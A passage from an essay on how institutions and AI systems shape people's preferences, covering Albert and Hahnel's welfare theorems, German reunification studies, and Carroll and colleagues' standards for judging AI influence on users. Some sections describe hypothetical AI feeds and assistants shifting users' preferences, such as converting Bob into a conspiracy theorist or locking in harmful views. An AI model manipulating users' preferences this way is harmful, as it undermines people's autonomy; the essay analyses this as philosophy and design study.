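According to Theorem 6.2, a rational person who expects the price of something to rise will in general plan to buy less of it and also try to want it less. If concert tickets are going to be expensive for the rest of her life, piano lessons are a poorer investment, so she takes fewer and grows up caring less about concerts. An economist may later find that she attends exactly as many concerts as she wants at the going price, but because her demand has adjusted to supply, this is no longer evidence that the economy served her well.

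Albert and Hahnel distinguish this from snobbery, which works in the opposite direction. A snob wants a thing more because it is expensive.

Rubinstein and Wolinsky give an example in which preferences rather than prices adjust until everyone is content. Two people each need a house, and they start with different values for house A and house B. The culture then changes everyone's values. For instance, it might multiply everyone's value for A by 10 and add 12 to everyone's value for B.

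| | Original value of A | Original value of B | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 20 | 15 |

Under their adjusted preferences, Ann wants house B and Ben wants house A. If Ann lives in B and Ben in A, neither wants to move, and Rubinstein and Wolinsky call this result efficient by those preferences. Under their original preferences, both would gain from swapping. If asked, both would say they are satisfied, so a Pareto test based on their answers would classify the allocation as efficient.

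This failure depends on how preferences adjust. If the culture can only multiply everyone's value for a given house by the same factor, the paper proves that every equilibrium is efficient by the original preferences. But an efficient outcome can still leave someone worse off. In another of the paper's examples, people trade at fixed prices and the outcome is efficient by the original preferences, yet one trader is worse off by those preferences than if he had kept what he started with.

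### What survives if the economy has no bias

Albert and Hahnel do not think changing tastes are enough to overturn the three standard theorems. They prove versions of all three for people who know exactly how their choices will change their tastes. In Theorem 6.4, the most important, any equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market is still a Pareto optimum, judged by each person's lifetime well-being. A system that responds perfectly to people's wants also responds to their wish for different wants. When several self-fulfilling paths exist, all of them are Pareto optimal by this standard, so efficiency does not require Gintis's planning board.

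This answers Gintis only in part. Pareto optimality means only that no feasible alternative is at least as good for everybody, and better for somebody, over a lifetime. It gives no basis for choosing between the opera-loving society and the other one, or between the coat town and the boot town.

The theorem that an equilibrium exists is less secure. Its proof, like the argument for a correct public forecast, requires that demand not jump when a price changes slightly. Changing tastes make such jumps more likely. A few music lessons may do nothing for a person's later enjoyment of symphonies, while a hundred may greatly increase it, so a slightly lower price could move someone from taking no lessons to taking many. Albert and Hahnel admit that the assumption of no jumps is dubious but accept it for the sake of argument.

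### How a small bias in supply grows

They then change one assumption, so that people pay the true social cost of everything except one activity, for which they pay more. This bias makes the effect of changing tastes much worse.

The model has four activities, for example concerts, piano lessons, football matches and football practice. Concerts are overpriced, and piano lessons increase a person's enjoyment of them. Football matches are correctly priced, and football practice increases a person's enjoyment of them. Albert and Hahnel consider five ways in which someone might respond to a future overcharge on concerts. She could keep her tastes and buy fewer tickets, as ordinary theory predicts. She could come to like concerts less and buy fewer still. Or she could come to like them more and buy fewer tickets than before, the same number or more.

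Only the second response is consistent with making the most of her life. Piano lessons are worth taking partly because they will improve the concerts she attends. If she is going to attend fewer concerts, the last lesson brings less benefit than before but costs the same, so she switches some of her time to football practice. This makes her like concerts less, and she attends even fewer. The oddest response, in which a higher price makes her attend more, was the hardest to rule out formally.

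Here is the effect with invented numbers and a simpler rule. A person has 100 to spend and spends half of it on a good that costs 10 to produce and sells for 10, so she buys 5. The price then rises to 12.5. With fixed tastes, she would still spend 50 on the good and buy 4. But as she adapts, the share of her money she spends on it falls to 0.4 and then to 0.3.

| Share of spending | Buys at 12.5 | Would buy at 10 with the same tastes | Apparent shortfall | Shortfall from the original 5 |
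|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The last column illustrates Theorem 6.6. Purchases fall further below the optimum than an economist who assumed fixed tastes would predict, and the gap grows with time. The original 5 is the right comparison only if her tastes would have stayed the same without the overcharge. Her characteristics also move further and further from those she would have developed in an economy without the bias (Theorem 6.7). Albert and Hahnel call this "self-warping", because she does it to herself and for good reasons.

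The fourth column illustrates Theorem 6.8, that the loss becomes hard to see. An economist who arrives at the last stage and takes the consumer's tastes as given calculates that removing the overcharge would raise her purchases by only 0.6. The harm also seems to shrink in money terms. Under the simplest utility function that gives constant shares of spending, she would at first need about 11.8 extra to be as well off at the high price as at the low one, and about 6.9 by the end. If she has forgotten that she could have developed other tastes, she will agree with the economist.

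An adjustment can be good for each person who makes it but bad for everyone taken together. Each unit she gives up saves her 12.5 but frees resources worth only 10. The other 2.5 was going to whoever collects the overcharge, so when her purchases fall from 4 to 2.4, they lose 4 in total. She has no reason to take that loss into account.

### The charge against planning, and the same charge against markets

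Albert and Hahnel apply this to central planning. They mainly object that it supplies too little self-managed work, in which people have a say over each decision in proportion to how much it affects them. Equal votes on a national plan cannot provide this, as the workers in the coat factory showed. Albert and Hahnel add that under the planning procedures, technical information goes up to the centre and only prices or orders come back, so workers never learn how their work fits in with anyone else's. Planners will also find it easier to hold one manager responsible than a council of workers, and the manager then needs authority over the workers.

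The theorems apply to work if we treat workers as buying jobs. Someone who wants more say at work pays for it, for example by accepting a lower wage. According to Theorem 9.1, a centrally planned economy charges too much for such jobs, so people do less self-managed work than would be best. Self-managed work corresponds to the good that costs 10 and sells for 12.5, and Theorem 9.2 follows from the earlier results. People who expect to spend their lives taking orders learn not to mind. They then ask for less say, the economy provides less, and apathy spreads. Planners could cite the lack of complaints as a sign that the system suits people.

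Markets have their own bias, because a buyer pays the full price of a thing even when some of its benefits go to other people. A woman who plants trees along her street pays for all of them but enjoys only a fraction of the benefit, so streets have too few trees. By the same logic, people in such a place will learn to care less about streets and more about private gardens. A planner who used market prices as the weights in her objective function would build this bias into the plan. In a later work, *The Growth Imperative*, Hahnel uses institutional biases and changing preferences to argue that private-enterprise markets have an unhealthy drive to grow, which threatens the environment.

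The theorems therefore give a reason to look for biases in both planning and markets, and to worry about even small ones, but they do not show which system is better. Albert and Hahnel favour a third system, decentralised and participatory planning, but if it mispriced anything, its members would adapt to the mispricing too.

They also warn against reading Theorem 9.2 as a prediction. Their models capture how institutions shape people, but not how resistance builds up. Because people adapt to the conditions they expect, their preferences depend heavily on whether they think the system will last. If workers begin to win control over the choice of machinery, it becomes sensible for others to want it too, and the process can reverse. On this account, a widespread belief that reform is coming would change what people want before any reform happened.

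### How much the theorems establish

The argument depends mostly on the claim that central planning leads to an overcharge for self-management. Albert and Hahnel defend this claim informally, without deriving it from a model of planning. They then assume a price above social cost, and Theorem 9.1 follows almost immediately. Their informal case is plausible if the centre chooses every factory's machines, but weaker if it sets only output targets and lets workers choose the methods. A planner who believed in self-management could even subsidise it, and by the same reasoning people would then come to want more say than is optimal.

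Albert and Hahnel accept that perfect foresight is unrealistic. They defend the assumption by arguing that welfare theory has always studied what fully rational people would do, and that a criticism is harder to dismiss if it holds even under such generous assumptions. But the assumption fits poorly with Theorem 6.8, because the loss becomes invisible only if people adapt without noticing or forget afterwards that they did. Either the people who foresee everything in Theorem 6.6 must become forgetful, or different people must do the adapting and forgetting.

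However, foresight may not be essential, since diners in the canteen come to like what they eat without planning to. Albert and Hahnel note that the divergence will be larger if doing something increases a person's taste for it. Ordinary habit would then have the same effect as rational planning, while a taste for novelty, or resentment at being denied something, would reduce the divergence.

They measure the divergence in quantities of goods, not satisfaction, which is a further limitation. The theorem does not specify how large the divergence is, and a gap can widen every year yet stay small. If the share of spending in the example started at 0.5 and moved half of the remaining distance to 0.4 each year, purchases would go from 4 to 3.6, 3.4 and 3.3, and would never fall below 3.2. In the model, even the slightest bias is enough to start the process, but its effect might also be slight.

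The deepest difficulty is that the formula for lifetime well-being adds up a person's satisfaction in each period, as judged by her tastes in that period. Real-time reward added up the two Bobs' ratings in the same way. In Albert and Hahnel's model, the person chooses for herself and knows everything that will follow, but this alone doesn't put satisfactions judged by different tastes on a common scale.

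An economist also can't find the right scale by watching what people buy. Suppose one life gives a woman 10 points when young and 10 when old, while another gives her 8 and then, with different tastes, 9. The first life has the higher total, 20 to 17. Now double every number in the utility function that describes her different tastes in old age. The doubled function predicts the same purchases, because it ranks everything in the same order, but the second life now has the higher total, 26 to 20. This is Pollak's problem again, and the economist still faces it even if people have perfect foresight.

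Albert and Hahnel liken someone whose tastes have changed to a "new person", and weighing the old person's satisfaction against the new one's raises much the same problem as comparing two people. Gowdy, in *The Revolution in Welfare Economics and Its Implications for Environmental Valuation*, concludes that research on endogenous preferences, along with older theoretical criticisms, makes comparisons of welfare between people unavoidable. Economists had adopted the Pareto test largely to avoid such comparisons. Albert and Hahnel are strictly correct that their theorems require no view about which human characteristics are better, but the theorems do require a scale for adding up satisfactions across different characteristics. They accept that economists will eventually have to ask what kind of people we want to become.

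### East and West Germans after 1990

The best-known attempt to measure how an economic system affects what people want uses the division of Germany. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist regime that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a great deal, while West Germans lived under capitalism. Reunification then put both populations under the same institutions. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared the two populations' views on what the state should do.

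In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), the researchers reason that East and West Germans should not differ systematically after reunification if political regimes have no effect on preferences. If communism did have an effect, it could have either turned people against an intrusive state or made them used to one. The researchers found that East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, even after allowing for economic incentives, such as the greater gain poorer people get from redistribution. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were also moving towards those of West Germans, and the researchers calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

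This tests preference shift better than most of the feed experiments could. Bowles proposed checking whether a difference in behaviour persists in other settings, and here the difference persisted after the communist institutions had gone. The difference still has more than one possible explanation. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the research, mentions indoctrination, such as teaching the virtues of communism in schools, which would be an effect of the regime but not of central planning itself. People may also favour redistribution because they believe that poverty is mostly bad luck, in which case the regime may have changed a belief rather than a preference.

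The original forecast now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed considerably. It also found signs that parents had passed these preferences on to children born after reunification, so a plan's effect on preferences could outlast everyone who lived under it.

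### Was Germany a natural experiment?

All these comparisons assume that East and West Germans would have had similar preferences if the country had never been divided. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) give three reasons to doubt this in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*.

- The later border is already visible in many social and economic statistics from before the Second World War.
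- The war and the occupying forces affected the two parts differently.
- About a fifth of the population moved from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not typical of the rest.

Migration alone could produce a gap. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 East Germans originally favoured a strong state, and that 20 of the other 60 left. Support among those who stayed would rise from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. Migration could also help explain why the difference is larger among older people, because everyone who left before 1961 belonged to the older generations.

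Becker and colleagues recommend a more cautious reading of the research on communism's lasting consequences, including those for political preferences, which seems right. They do not claim that communism had no effect. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln may well be right about the direction of the effect, but part of the gap they found probably predates the regime or resulted from who left. The convergence since 1990 is easier to explain if institutions do influence preferences, although migration since reunification and the deaths of older people could also contribute.

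Comparing East Germans with one another avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on the old border. Marginal Revolution's *Communism still matters liberty still matters* (2020) quotes research by Laudenbach, Malmendier and Niessen-Ruenzi on how people from the East invest. The lasting effects of communism reversed among people who had bad experiences under it, such as pollution, religious oppression or a lack of Western television. The same system therefore seems to have pushed people in opposite directions depending on how it treated them, which supports Albert and Hahnel's caveat about resistance. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who suffered religious oppression probably already differed from their neighbours.

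The same researchers found that East Germans held less diversified portfolios, chose products with higher fees and earned lower returns for the risk they took. These investors may be content with their choices, but an outsider can say that they lost money without judging their tastes, a simple measure of harm that most other cases don't allow.

### What the German evidence leaves open

None of this research tests Theorem 9.2 directly. Views on redistribution are different from the wish for a say at work, and a person could want both generous pensions and a role in running her factory. A closer test would have been to ask East and West German workers, soon after reunification, how much pay they would give up for more control over their jobs, and then to ask them again as they gained experience of different workplaces.

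Markets may also have made West Germans want less from the state, although the comparison is usually cited as evidence that communism made East Germans want more. Bowles expects markets to influence tastes and values as other institutions do. Researchers cannot tell from the difference alone which group's preferences changed. They would need to know what Germans would have wanted under neither system, and no such group exists.

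Rubinstein and Wolinsky suggest that an experiment could test their idea. Researchers would limit what people could have for some time and then find out what they had come to prefer. Because the researchers would assign the limits themselves, they would not have to account for who had moved where beforehand. Such a study could show whether people adapt to scarcity over weeks or months, though it could hardly reproduce forty-five years of it.

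## Which preferences should define the optimum

Suppose researchers knew exactly how communism had changed what East Germans wanted. A government that wished to serve them after 1990 could have based its policies on the preferences they had, the ones they would have had without communism, or the ones they were about to acquire under capitalism. Each choice might have led to different policies, and no further fact about East Germans would have determined which preferences the government should use.

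The canteen illustrated normative ambiguity, in which no single policy is best by every set of preferences a person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues use each set to evaluate everything that happens to the person, including what happens while she has different preferences. A policy is best by that set if no other policy has a higher expected total. Bob's situation is ambiguous because original Bob always wants the system to leave him alone and influenced Bob never does. Changing tastes alone do not produce ambiguity. If a woman's taste in music changes every year but she would always want a doctor to set her broken leg, it is clear that the doctor should set it.

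### Why knowing every preference would not help

Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge, as Hayek does in his easy case. Their designer knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how each action would change them, so the ambiguity cannot come from poor measurement.

Treating preferences as one more fact about the situation, like the weather, does not settle which preferences should define the optimum. A single formula could give the value of each action for a person with given preferences, just as an umbrella's usefulness depends on whether it is raining. But showing Bob the content changes his preferences, so the designer must still choose whether the formula uses his rating from before the change, his rating from after it, or some other rating. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories, she can always rewrite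 the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed goal, but the rewriting does not help her choose how to score them.

A formula that uses only the ratings cannot treat Bob differently from Diana, the woman with the AI trainer, either, because their ratings are identical. The designer could separate the two cases by adding facts, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false, but she would then be relying on her own view of which facts matter. A feed also influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, where she would find it much harder to choose the relevant facts.

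### Preferences at the time and preferences at the end

The most familiar standard is real-time reward, which rates each moment by the preferences the person has then. It is appealing because she is the one living through that moment. But as we saw earlier, adding up ratings from different versions of her can favour a course that all of them would reject. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" view of well-being in 1986.

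A defender could answer that all the versions are mistaken, because the influenced life contains more satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect a verdict that every version shares, since each version could have taken the extra satisfaction into account. Their answer is convincing if the ratings are considered judgements, but less so if they only measure how pleasant each moment feels.

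Another standard judges the whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. This suits cases of learning. A girl who hated piano practice may be glad of it at thirty, when she knows more about music than she did at eight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul defended a version of this standard in 2019, proposing that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards.

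But the final-preferences standard gives no weight to objections people have beforehand, so it leaves a system free to change people. Under preferences at the time, converting Bob is worthwhile only if the system counts at least three steps, whereas under final preferences one step is enough, because the influenced Bob already judges the result. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

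### Initial preferences

A designer could have the system evaluate every outcome by the person's initial preferences. The system would then gain nothing by replacing those preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. This resembles the present-aim theory that Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), according to which people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to later aims.

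Under this standard, the system preserves a person's starting preferences whether they are good or bad. If it first meets Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way. If he drifts back to his original views by chance, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every year might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is. They also imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

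Lock-in can also keep people from discovering what they might like. In the paper's cooking game, a player and a robot make onion soup together, and doing a job makes the player enjoy it more. Suppose she at first cares only about the score and delivering finished soups. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, because she might start to like working with onions and deliver fewer soups. This is true even when adding the onion would raise their score.

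Even a system that serves someone's initial preferences can change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a reluctant poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even though he does not expect it to make him happy. He never gets round to it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes the life and no longer wants it. Because only his initial preferences count, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him at it. As a poet he rates each step at −10, but the conclusion would be the same if he rated it at −1,000.

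Many people choose hard lives for the sake of something other than happiness, and a friend who encouraged Derek to try poetry would have done nothing wrong. The problem arises when he wants to stop, because a friend would listen to him, while a system that follows only his earlier preferences would not take the change into account.

### Preferences without the system

People's preferences also develop on their own, so a designer could judge each step by the inaction baseline, meaning the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had not acted. Path-specific objectives do much the same. A teenager whose tastes would have matured anyway then benefits from her later judgement, which she would not if the designer used her initial preferences.

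Under this standard, the best outcome for Derek is still to be a poet, because he would have kept that ambition without the assistant. The standard also doesn't count improvements that only the system could bring about. Suppose a reading app teaches a man to love Russian novels, which he would never have opened otherwise. Judged by the preferences he would have had without the app, the evenings he spends reading them are a waste of time.

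A stricter version has the system maximise people's satisfaction at each moment but forbids it from altering how their preferences develop. This protects both Bob and Derek. However, in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows the system only to do nothing. A therapist who followed this rule would have to turn away clients who came because they wanted to change.

The designer could also make the system count only the next step, judged by current preferences, so that it does not pursue future gains. Such a system can still change people by accident, as clickbait shows. It also keeps showing Bob what he currently wants after he has been influenced, and it pushes Derek into poetry because the ambitious Derek approves of each push.

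### Informed and idealised preferences

All these standards use preferences that the person has, had or would have had in ordinary life. Some philosophers instead ask what she would want under better conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows everything, and Richard Brandt's later version is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

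This works well when a preference depends on a plain mistake. A woman who wants to eat a mushroom because she thinks it is harmless does not, in the sense that matters, want to be poisoned. But nobody can put her in the ideal condition and ask, so the system has to estimate her answer. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person wants and how rational she is. Suppose a man announces that he is giving up doughnuts and then eats one. He may have wanted to abstain and lacked the willpower, or he may have wanted the doughnut all along and made the announcement to please his wife. His behaviour fits both explanations, so the observer has to assume which kinds of choice count as mistakes.

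Franklin and colleagues also point out that people can disagree about which conditions are ideal. A person may feel that her true preferences emerge when she is angry or in love, and she may not recognise a calm, impartial observer as a better version of herself. A designer must know what kind of person someone wants to be in order to describe her ideal self.

Even with imperfect estimates, correcting obvious false beliefs would probably do a lot of good, but it would solve only part of the problem. A person who knew everything about life as a jazz musician and as a farmer could still come to love either, depending on which she tried.

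### Improvements that every self would accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that avoids choosing among a person's possible selves, meaning the same person with different preferences she could come to have. A policy passes only if every possible self would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for one self is worse for another.

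In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to choose either career or leave Taylor undecided. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying undecided is the worst option. The AI may therefore recommend either career, though the standard gives it no reason to prefer one.

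The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had a similar idea in 2022 while criticising Paul and Sunstein. If a nudge can manipulate people into approving of it, their approval afterwards is little evidence that it benefited them. He suggested requiring that they judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' standard extends this requirement to long sequences of actions and to every preference that could arise along the way.

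It has the advantage of not comparing the strength of one self's feelings with another's. But each self has a veto, including selves that would exist only if the system created them. If tired Diana objects to a nudge, the trainer has to leave her on the sofa. Often the only policy that no self vetoes is inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest that designers who find no acceptable action should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot, which doesn't have to be built, but it is less useful to someone who has to act anyway, such as a cook who has to make lunch.

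### What the canteen should serve

The table applies all eight standards to earlier examples, assuming that each person starts with the original preferences. "Influence" means showing Bob the content, nudging Diana or encouraging Derek. In the canteen example, each meal scores one point if it satisfies the preferences used to judge it, and the table compares serving A for ten days with serving B for ten days.

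| Standard | Bob and Diana | Derek | Canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | Influence | Leave alone | A, by about 800 to 755 |
| Final preferences | Influence | Influence | A, by about 952 to 941 |
| Initial preferences | Leave alone | Influence | A, by 550 to 450 |
| Preferences without the system | Leave alone | Influence | A, by 550 to 450 |
| Preferences at the time, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Neither |
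| Current preferences, next step only | Leave alone | Influence | A |
| One privileged set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Improvement by every set | Leave alone | Leave alone | Either |

Under final preferences, the best plan is to make Derek a poet until the last moment and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for the final judgement. He then approves of all the years he hated as a poet.

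In the canteen, A wins on five standards, but some of those results depend on the assumption that both dishes win people over equally fast. If B converts 25% of the remaining diners a day, while A still converts 20%, B wins on final preferences, as before. On preferences at the time, A still wins over ten days, by about 799 to 792, but B wins if the manager counts fifteen days or more. A wins on initial preferences and on preferences without the system whatever the rates, because those standards don't count converts.

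A ban on influencing diners' tastes would exclude both dishes, because either one changes somebody's tastes, so the manager could comply only by closing. Even serving A on a random 55% of days would break the rule, because individual diners would still change their minds although the average split would stay where it started.

If "doing nothing" means serving no lunch, and every diner would rather eat either dish than go without, then both dishes and any mixture of them pass the test of improvement by every set of preferences. If the canteen already serves A and "doing nothing" means continuing to serve it, switching to B fails the test because B is worse by any set that favours A, so the result depends on which dish the canteen was already serving.

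### Sour grapes

These standards treat preferences as scores and specify which scores to use. Some philosophers ask instead whether some preferences deserve less weight because of how people came to have them. The best-known text on this question is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this kind of change adaptive preference formation. It happens unintentionally and relieves the frustration of wanting something you can't have.

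Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to criticise judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he no longer wants. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not get them, so his contentment is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach.

Elster distinguished sour grapes from other ways of adjusting to circumstances, such as character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her own desires, and learning from experience. An adapted preference tends to reverse as soon as the other option becomes available. By contrast, a woman who has lived in both the city and the country, and has found that she prefers the country, will probably still prefer it after moving back to the city. The canteen diners' preferences look adapted by this test, because they come to want whichever dish the manager serves.

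Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who have long lived with deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to desire only what seems possible. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. The widows may have felt well or may have thought they had no right to complain. Either way, a government that relied on these answers to allocate medical care would have favoured the widowers.

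Sen concluded that we should judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat more. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. She described badly malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. They then began to demand improvements, as we would expect from Elster's test if their earlier acceptance was adaptive.

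Critics find this paternalistic, since an outsider with a list overrules what people say about their own lives. Nussbaum replies that the list guarantees options without requiring anybody to use them. A woman with access to a doctor may still decline to go. This answers the objection about individual choices better than the objection about the list, because somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Sen preferred to leave that to public discussion, but the participants' views about which capabilities matter may also have adapted to the conditions they grew up in.

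Under the capability view, the canteen should offer two dishes. If the kitchen can cook only one, the view gives a reason to reject an unhealthy dish but little basis for choosing between two equally nutritious ones. This limit may be a strength, because a choice between two good lunches is probably not a question of justice.

### A defence of adaptive preferences

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replied to the critics by arguing that many preferences people form in response to their options are rational and worth pursuing. A boy who wants to play professional basketball but will never be tall enough may turn to chess and come to love it. His love of chess is adaptive, but it would be strange to treat it as a defect, or to go on judging his life by his earlier preference for basketball. Few preferences would be left if we discarded all those that were partly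 shaped by limited options.

Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person who holds them would judge them. The chess player would stand by his preference if he thought about where it came from. The fox might not, because his new opinion rests on a false belief about how the grapes taste.

But people can adapt their appraisals as well. A widow who thinks she has no right to complain may still endorse that view after careful thought. Bruckner's test detects self-deception better than it detects thorough socialisation. The test could require reflection under better conditions, such as after meeting women who live differently, but this again relies on idealised preferences, and what counts as ideal is disputed.

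Elster and Bruckner may disagree less than it seems, because a preference can help to answer two separate questions, what to give a person now and whether her society has treated her well. The chess player's preferences are a good guide to choosing his birthday present, but we can't use them to judge whether a club was right to exclude him from basketball. The concert-goer in Albert and Hahnel's theory adapted to an unfair price for good reasons and might well endorse the result, but we can respect her present tastes and still object to the price.

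### Weighing one self against another

Even without a planner, a person who is about to change her own life has to compare her possible selves. Krister Bykvist showed how awkward this can be in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010). Suppose you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. If your preferences determine which life is better for you, then whichever life you choose, the other one is better for you.

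Bykvist's solution is to judge each life only by how you would feel about it while living it. Suppose that if you were married, you would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, but if you were single, you would rate single life 5 and marriage 7. The solution compares the 4 for marriage with the 5 for single life, so single life is better for you, even though you would spend it wishing you were married.

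Bykvist's rule gives a definite answer, but it requires comparing your married self's rating with your single self's. It also relies on the preferences of whoever you become, which Carroll and colleagues consider doubtful if somebody else has influenced that person. The rule would rank the conspiracy theorist's life as better, because influenced Bob rates conspiracy content at 100 while original Bob rates being left alone at 10.

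In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people should make decisions using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves, and that they may give some selves more weight than others. Original Bob could then give influenced Bob very little weight. The proposal opposes Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 view that we cannot make our biggest decisions rationally because they change the standards by which we judge them. Paul, who had also argued that some experiences change people too much for ordinary rational choice, did not find Pettigrew's solution convincing.

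Carroll and colleagues consider it an advance but raise two problems. The first is that people may not follow through on their plans if they reset the weights at each decision. Suppose that at each decision a music student gives 60% of the weight to her current values and 40% to her values at the other stage of her life, before or after her training. As a student, she rates a teaching career at 10 and a touring career at 0. She knows that after her training she will rate teaching at 0 and touring at 12.

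| When she decides | Teaching | Touring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | Teaching |
| After training | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | Touring |

She trains to teach and then goes on tour, even though she foresaw everything that happened. She could avoid this by fixing the weights permanently, but then her student self would control the rest of her life, as it would if her initial preferences defined the optimum.

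The other problem is that the ratings may already include the weights. Original Bob's −100 for conspiracy content probably reflects his low opinion of the man he would become. If he also gives that man's ratings a low weight, he counts the same objection twice.

### Judging how the change came about

Each of these approaches needs a way to tell a trustworthy self from a manipulated one. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it often describes how a government came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies.

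Three of Ammann's examples involve people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches a stream of recommended videos and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same preference, so anyone who objects only to Elsa's case must be objecting to the process. Ammann proposes that what matters is how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Unlike Elsa, Daniel could have stopped at any time. Finley falls in between, because nobody forced them to watch, but the company recommending the videos profits from making it hard to stop.

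Daniel can't yet appreciate the jazz he is trying to love, so it is unclear what reason he has to listen to it. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can rationally work towards values they only partly grasp. Daniel's suspicion that jazz has something to offer is enough to justify listening, and his reasons improve as he learns to appreciate the music.

The ability to stop cannot be the whole test, because some good changes work only if people can't easily back out. An alcoholic may ask a clinic to keep him for a month even if he begs to leave. Counting his earlier request as his way of directing the process gives his earlier self authority over his later one, which is the problem Alice's assistant faces when she asks for fast food.

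A seemingly simpler standard is consent, under which a change is acceptable if the person agreed to it in advance and knew what it involved. But she may not be able to know this beforehand. Paul argues that nobody can fully imagine being a parent before becoming one, and parenthood also changes what people care about. Consenting to each small step does not guarantee an acceptable result either, as Pollak's example of the smoker showed. A better version would ask people to consent to the method instead of the outcome and to renew their consent at intervals, but this would not solve the smoker's case because he would still renew his consent.

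Other standards depend on whether an influence works through a person's reasoning. Franklin and colleagues cite Sunstein, who considers an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence violates autonomy because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand. Under these standards, learning and deliberate self-improvement are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. A 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act applied a narrower standard, prohibiting subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and cause harm.

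This standard may reject too many preferences. If Bowles is right that people pick up most preferences roughly as they pick up an accent, then most of what anyone likes has little to do with reasons. A more lenient test is whether a person would keep the preference after learning where it came from. Someone who learns that she likes cardamom because her grandmother cooked with it will probably go on liking it, but she may feel differently about a product if she learns that she wants it because an app showed it to her whenever she felt lonely.

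People also have views about what they want to want, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they point out that a person can have sexist or racist instincts and wish to lose them. They add that people have preferences about how their preferences form, so someone might welcome a love of jazz but object to acquiring it from a cult. A designer can ask about these preferences before the system changes anything. They also explain, without appealing to an outsider's values, why Daniel and Elsa differ.

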